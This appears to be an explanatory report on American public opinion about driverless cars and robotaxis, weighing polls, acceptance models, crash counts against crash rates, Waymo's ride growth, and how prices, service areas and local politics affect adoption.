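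Crashes can affect the future of driverless cars even if national opinion hardly changes, because a few hundred angry people in one district can matter a great deal to a local politician without showing up in a national poll. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes local protests after Waymo cars killed animals, including a small dog. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder responded by urging state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars could operate in their communities.

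The number of crashes in the news will probably grow even if the cars keep getting safer. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while the number per mile fell and most were minor. If a company drives four times as far and crashes three-quarters as often per mile, it has three times as many crashes:

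4 × 0.75 = 3

Readers see the count of three and rarely the rate of 0.75. Biały and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which fear of automated vehicles increased with the number of accidents reported. If people respond to the count and not the rate, the cars could become less popular as their use grows and accidents add up. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, warned in Smart Cities Dive against "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

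### Why riders like the cars more

In October 2025, one in ten Americans told Gallup they had ridden in a driverless car. According to James, these riders were more likely than other people to see the cars as safer, to expect them to be common within five years and to say they would own or lease one. A review cited by Biały and colleagues also found that people with experience of automated features in ordinary cars were more accepting of automated vehicles.

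Gallup's riders may have favoured the cars before they rode in one, so their views don't show that a ride makes people favour the cars. They were mostly men, people under 50, college graduates, people with higher incomes and residents of cities or suburbs. With the partial exception of city residents, these groups already favour the cars in other polls. Similarly, drivers may buy a car with lane centring because they already trust automation more.

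An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 20% of people are enthusiasts and 80% are not, and that a ride changes nobody's mind. If 30% of the enthusiasts have taken a ride and 5% of the others have, then 10% of the population have ridden:

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%

Enthusiasts make up 60% of the riders but only about 16% of everyone else. A pollster would find a 44-point gap between riders and non-riders, even though riding had no effect.

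SAE International surveyed people at demonstration rides and asked about their enthusiasm before and after. The Truth About Cars' *SAE Consumer Autonomous Driving Study Finds… Public Acceptance?* reports results from nearly 1,400 participants at four events, only 6% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car before. After the ride, 76% thought the experience was similar to or better than being driven by a human.

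The same people answered before and after the ride, so differences between riders and non-riders don't affect the comparison, but the sample includes only people who came to a demonstration of self-driving cars. About 82% were enthusiastic before the ride, at a time when AAA found 71% of drivers afraid. Nearly 10% said their enthusiasm had increased, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by SAE's marketing chief that the ride spurred enthusiasm among nearly all of them. The published summary does not give the share whose enthusiasm fell. Even among these willing riders, 92% wanted an emergency stop.

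The simulator and video experiments give better evidence that good driving builds trust, though their participants were in no danger. A convincing study of real rides would offer free trips by lottery to people who had not asked for them, then compare trust between winners and losers. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, also calls for research that follows people over time as they see more of the cars.

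Even a study like that would measure comfort more than knowledge. At the IIHS rates, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 156,000 chance of a reportable crash in a Waymo and 1 in 49,000 with a human driver. Nearly every ride with either ends without incident, so a passenger can learn almost nothing about which is safer from even a hundred pleasant trips. She does learn that the car stops at red lights and that she can relax, which may be enough for her to ride again. In a car that still needs supervision, the same experience could lead her to trust it too much.

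Seeing other people ride may also build trust. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about robotaxi services already in operation, more than 76% of respondents said that seeing more people use robotaxis increased their own trust. People can misjudge what changed their minds, but this answer fits the way many new products spread. About 66% of respondents agreed that the cars were safe, and 5% disagreed.

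### Familiarity with AI and familiarity with driving

Related experience can raise or lower acceptance. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, asked representative samples of 1,000 US adults each in 2018 and 2020 whether they supported autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. They found that people familiar with AI were more favourable to most of its uses, but that people were less willing to hand over tasks they were used to doing themselves.

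The evidence linking first-hand experience to trust is fairly strong. The 2020 survey scored each person from 0 to 5 on use and knowledge of AI. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and education, support for autonomous vehicles was 9% higher among people with high scores than among those with low scores. Nearly all of that difference came from using AI, for example at home or to choose films. Correctly answering questions about machine learning had no significant link with support. Similarly, in J.D. Power's index, Americans' understanding of full automation improved but their confidence did not rise.

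More than 60% of people in every group that had used ride-sharing apps before the pandemic supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42% of the 564 people who had not used them. The difference was still nearly 20% after the researchers adjusted for demographics and experience with AI. They reason that someone who already lets a stranger drive has less to give up when software takes over. App users may also like trying new services, which the survey did not measure.

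The evidence for contempt is weaker. People without a licence supported automated cars more than licence holders did, as would be expected if driving makes people reluctant to give it up. Their average support was 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.37 for licence holders. But only 123 people had no licence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because patients never operate on themselves, but they found no significant difference.

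## From acceptance to use

Survey answers about trust predict people's stated intentions much better than their behavior. Waymo's weekly rides have grown about tenfold since 2024, yet Americans are no more likely than in 2018 to say they would own or lease a driverless car. At home, people use devices every day that they do not fully trust. Robotaxi growth so far has depended more on service areas, prices and laws than on national opinion, though opinion helps shape the laws.

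### What acceptance models explain

Researchers often judge an acceptance model by how much of the variation in people's intentions it explains. The model in *Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (Saravanos, Pissadaki and colleagues, 2024) explained 88% of the variation in 358 Americans' intention to use Level 3 cars, in which a person must stay ready to take over.

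Their model, which is related to Davis's earlier technology acceptance model, links intention to five beliefs: that the car would be useful, that it would be easy to use, that it would be enjoyable, that the person would have the support they need to use it, and that people who matter to them would want them to use it. This last belief, called social influence, had the strongest direct link with intention (path coefficient 0.566), followed by usefulness (0.255). The other three had no statistically significant direct link.

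Social influence and usefulness account for most of the 88%. They correlate with intention at 0.859 and 0.809, and with each other at 0.750. Together they explain

(0.859² + 0.809² − 2 × 0.859 × 0.809 × 0.750) / (1 − 0.750²) = 0.80,

or 80% of the variation. The other eight points come from the remaining beliefs and 66 extra terms for age, gender and experience with driver assistance. With that many terms and only 358 people, some of the gain is probably chance. The correlation of 0.859 is also suspiciously high. People who like the idea of the car may simply assume that their friends and family would approve.

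Trust may matter even though it is not one of the five beliefs, since someone who distrusts the software is unlikely to think it useful. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2020 study of Hong Kong drivers in which a model that included trust explained 68% of the variation in intention. That is less than a model without trust explained. The percentage depends on which questions researchers ask and how similar those questions are, so it does not show how much trust matters.

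*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, repeatedly link acceptance to trust, usefulness, risk, safety, enjoyment, social influence and ease of use. The strength of these links varies with the region, the level of automation and whether people would own the vehicle, so no single number describes the effect of trust.

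Saravanos analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. Their intention to use Level 3 cars depended mainly on usefulness, social influence and enjoyment, while age and gender mattered little. Men and young people are keener in most polls, probably because they hold more favourable beliefs, and the model already accounts for those beliefs. The model did not include a measure of trust.

In some models, "trust" means something else. *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* (Soto, Nazari and Noruzoliaee, 2023) used a 2019 survey of 3,723 Californians to study why some people would rather own a driverless vehicle than use a shared one. Expected enjoyment had the strongest link with preferring to own, followed by practical benefits such as being able to travel when tired. The study measured trust with one statement about sharing a vehicle with strangers, which about two-thirds of respondents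 disagreed with. People who did not mind sharing with strangers leaned towards shared vehicles, but the statement did not measure whether they trusted the software.

The Californian model also fits the answers poorly. It scored 0.17 and 0.13 on two standard measures of misfit, where researchers look for values below 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. Soto and colleagues attribute the poor fit to their large sample.

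All of these models predict whether people intend to use the technology, not whether they later do. If intention had, hypothetically, a correlation of 0.5 with later use, it would explain 25% of the variation in use (0.5²). A model that explains 88% of the variation in intention would then explain about 22% of the variation in use (0.88 × 0.25), assuming beliefs affect use only through intention.

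The Wuhan survey in *From Trial to Deployment* comes closer to real use, because Baidu runs a large robotaxi service there and 60% of the 336 respondents had ridden in a robotaxi. They ranked a robotaxi, a taxi, public transport and a private car for ten real trips, with times and prices from real services. Concern about cost and intention to use robotaxis best predicted how often people ranked the robotaxi first. The role of trust, which the researchers combined with support for government policy, was less clear. The choices were still hypothetical, and the researchers recruited many of the respondents at robotaxi pick-up points.

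### Planning to buy

Saravanos and colleagues cite a survey of 9,118 drivers in eight European countries, in which 28% planned to buy a Level 3 car once one was available. Mercedes put a Level 3 system on sale, which at first worked only in traffic at up to 60 km/h, but it has dropped the system from the new S-Class, as Matta reported. The drivers who planned to buy a Level 3 car may have been sincere, but they were probably imagining a cheaper one that could drive itself on more roads.

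James reports that in Gallup's October 2025 poll, 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018, and another 34% expected this within six to ten years. But the share who would own or lease one if they became widely available was 19% in both years, and 73% would rather own a car they drive themselves, about the same as in 2018 (75%).

Those answers are consistent if people expect robotaxis to become widespread but don't want a driverless car of their own. Gallup asked about owning or leasing, so someone who would happily take a robotaxi to the airport but prefers to drive to work would probably be among the 73%. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse robotaxis with privately owned driverless cars, although the two are likely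 to affect traffic and jobs quite differently. The steady 19% is therefore weak evidence about demand for robotaxis.

### How many Americans have ridden

Three national surveys within six months produced different results. The most recent, reported by Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car*, had 8,567 respondents.

| Source and date | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| James (Gallup), October 2025 | Whether they had ever ridden in a driverless car | 10% |
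| Bishop (Pew), February 2026 | "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", defined as one without a driver | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February to March 2026 | "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?" | 7% |

Growth cannot explain why the earliest poll has the highest figure, because the number of people who have ever ridden can hardly fall over a few months. Wording probably explains some of the difference. The question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is in the present tense, so someone who took one robotaxi ride on holiday might say no, although Bishop reports the 5% as people who have taken a ride. Pew's definition also excludes riding in a friend's Tesla with Autopilot on, which some of Gallup's respondents may have counted.

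When an experience is rare, a few mistaken answers make a large difference. If 5% of people have ridden and one in twenty of the others wrongly says yes, a poll will find

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975,

or nearly 10%.

Ride counts suggest that Gallup's 10% figure is too high. Waymo (2026), by far the largest US operator, had provided just over 20 million rides by February 2026. According to *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, a study of robotaxis in California, the average trip carried about 1.4 passengers. At that rate, Waymo's rides amount to about 28 million passenger trips. Ten percent of the roughly 265 million US adults is about 27 million people. For Gallup's figure to be right, nearly every passenger would have had to be an American adult who rode only once. Gallup also asked four months earlier, when the total was lower.

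Pew's 5% would mean about 13 million people averaging two trips each. That is possible but looks high, because regular customers take many more. LABarometer (2026), a University of Southern California survey, found that 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Los Angeles is one of Waymo's established markets, so the true national share in early 2026 was probably below 5%.

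In Pew's figures, adults who would be comfortable in a driverless car are also much more likely to have ridden in one. Bishop reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Of every 1,000 adults, about 50 had ridden in one, and 20 of them would be that comfortable, as would about 48 of the other 950. So about 30% of the most comfortable people (20 of 68) had ridden in a driverless car, compared with about 3% of everyone else.

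Comfort and riding are strongly linked, but seven in ten of the most comfortable people had never ridden, and most riders were not in the most comfortable group. Some of the link probably exists because riding makes people more comfortable, so comfort beforehand would be a weaker predictor of riding than it appears here.

### More rides, similar opinions

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 250,000 in April 2025. Sacra, a research company that covers private firms, still gives "more than 500,000" for November 2026, with about 4,000 vehicles, but ridership could have grown a good deal since March.

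California's regulator publishes exact counts of driverless rides. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the state had 1,528,823 in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier.

National opinion has moved much less. Molla (2025), in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*, reported in August 2025 that about 70% of Americans would not ride in a robotaxi, much the same as at the start of that summer, although the service had since expanded. Opinion has shown some signs of warming since then, including the rise in enthusiasm that YouGov measured between September 2025 and May 2026. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, also suggests that Americans may be warming to the cars. But YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that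 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

Waymo can grow without changing many minds because it needs few customers. At 500,000 rides a week and 1.4 passengers per ride, it provides about 36 million passenger trips a year. The 23% of adults who told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car are about 61 million people. If each of them took one ride every 20 months, they would account for all of those trips.

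Many of the customers already used ride-hailing services with human drivers. YipitData compared the receipts of 268 early Waymo customers with those of 9,493 Uber riders in the same cities who had never used Waymo. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo customers took an average of 22.8 ride-hailing trips and the others took 12.9. A year later, Uber trips had fallen by nearly the same percentage in both groups (13.8% and 13.2%), while the Waymo customers' total trips had risen 11%. This suggests they took robotaxis mostly in addition to Uber. The Waymo customers were unusually heavy users in three areas, so other customers may behave differently.

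### Using what you distrust

People may use a car service even if they do not rate it as safe. In the LABarometer survey of Los Angeles residents, 12% rated services like Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, yet 28% had used one in the past year, so at least 16% had used a service they did not rate as safe. The survey also found that 9% rated robotaxis safe from accidents, a share that was not statistically different from the one for Uber and Lyft.

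People compare a ride with the alternatives, and they care about more than crashes. Robotaxis did better on safety from harassment and crime, with 23% rating them safe, compared with 17% for ride-hailing with a driver. Nearly all of that difference came from women, of whom 21% rated robotaxis safe and 13% rated ride-hailing with a driver safe. A woman who thinks a robotaxi is slightly more likely to crash could still reasonably choose one late at night.

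People also use AI software they distrust. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* found that two in three Americans who use AI say they do not trust the tools, while 73% like using them for personal tasks. Users can check or ignore an answer, so they can get some benefit from a tool they distrust.

Smart-home devices have spread in a similar way. About a third of US adults have a smart speaker, although only 35% of the voice-assistant owners whom Haney and colleagues surveyed thought the device was secure. A speaker is cheap, and an owner who changes her mind can unplug it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker costs $40, is worth $200 to someone who ends up liking it and is worth nothing to someone who doesn't. A buyer who thinks she has only a 30% chance of liking it still expects to gain:

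0.3 × $200 − $40 = $20

Homes also become automated one device at a time. A family may buy a speaker one year, a doorbell the next and a thermostat after that, without deciding whether to trust an AI-run home. This may be why so many homes contain these devices while fewer than a third of AHS's respondents would let AI run everything.

Driver assistance spread in the same piecemeal way, and drivers in AAA's polls want more of it. Buying a driverless car, by contrast, means spending a lot of money and handing over all the driving in one step. A robotaxi falls in between, because the customer buys one ride at a time and can go back to Uber the next day, though a serious crash can't be undone. This may partly explain why robotaxi rides have multiplied while the share of Americans who would own a driverless car has stayed at 19%.

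### Price, coverage and law

Many people would refuse a robotaxi even if they had no worries about crashes. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans described by hi-tech.ua, 53% were unwilling to use one and another 26% would not consider it at all. When asked to imagine that the cars were completely safe, 42% were still unwilling and 22% still would not consider it. Assuming perfect safety therefore reduced refusals from 79% to 64%, or by about a fifth. Some of those who still refused may not have accepted the premise, and others may have their own car and not need a taxi.

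Price has deterred some people who want a ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.6% of people in the highest-income households had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.4% in the lowest. In San Francisco, though, Waymo's gap with Uber and Lyft on price and waiting time had already narrowed a few months before that survey. This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) reports this from data on nearly 100,000 rides over the 2025 holiday season. In Wuhan, Baidu subsidised its fares to about a third of what a taxi cost and drew large numbers of riders.

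Most Americans also live outside the areas that robotaxis serve. Compton reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening its service there in September 2026. The service areas are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando and San Diego within one week in October.

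The type of road also matters. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to return to them at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo provided about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, and about 357,000 in September. Customers' trust is unlikely to have grown enough in a month to explain this increase, though the end of the summer holidays may have contributed to it.

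Laws determine where companies can operate. In August 2026, California's regulator approved a wider service area for Waymo covering 18 counties, up from the five in its previous filing. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but that progress is much slower in places without rules on robotaxis. Waymo's public count was still "more than 500,000" weekly trips in November, so it looks unlikely to reach a million by the end of the year.

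Demand may be starting to limit growth too. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California but provided 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but that Waymo may also have sent empty cars to prepare new areas or used its cars less efficiently while they were returning to freeways. If the share of empty miles stays high once the new areas are open, a lack of willing customers will become the more likely explanation.

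### People who never ride

Waymo can ignore most people who would refuse to ride, but politicians can't, because those people vote and share the streets with the cars. Public opposition can therefore lead to local rules that slow the growth of robotaxis, even where there are plenty of customers.

Empty cars are one source of conflict. In Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, argues that robotaxis add traffic by driving empty, which makes crashes more likely even if the robotaxis do not cause them. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* cites a 2026 study of the city that found individual interest in robotaxis but less broader social acceptance.

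People tend to want self-driving cars regulated whether or not they like them. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to think so as people who had not, so pressure for regulation will not necessarily fall as more people ride.

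People seem to view robotaxis more favorably where they already operate. InsideEVs reports a survey in which 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. Familiarity may explain the difference, but Waymo also launches more slowly where the law is unsettled, so its cities may have been more favorable to begin with. Even in Waymo's areas, only 52% of people thought robotaxis should be legal, according to Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*.

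Better driving would not answer every objection. The University of California San Diego study of Pew's 2021 data linked Americans' willingness to use driverless cars to their fears about job losses and income inequality, according to KPBS (2026). In Wuhan, ride-hailing drivers saw robotaxis as direct competitors, and only about 20% of the drivers researchers approached filled in the survey, compared with about half of the other people they approached.
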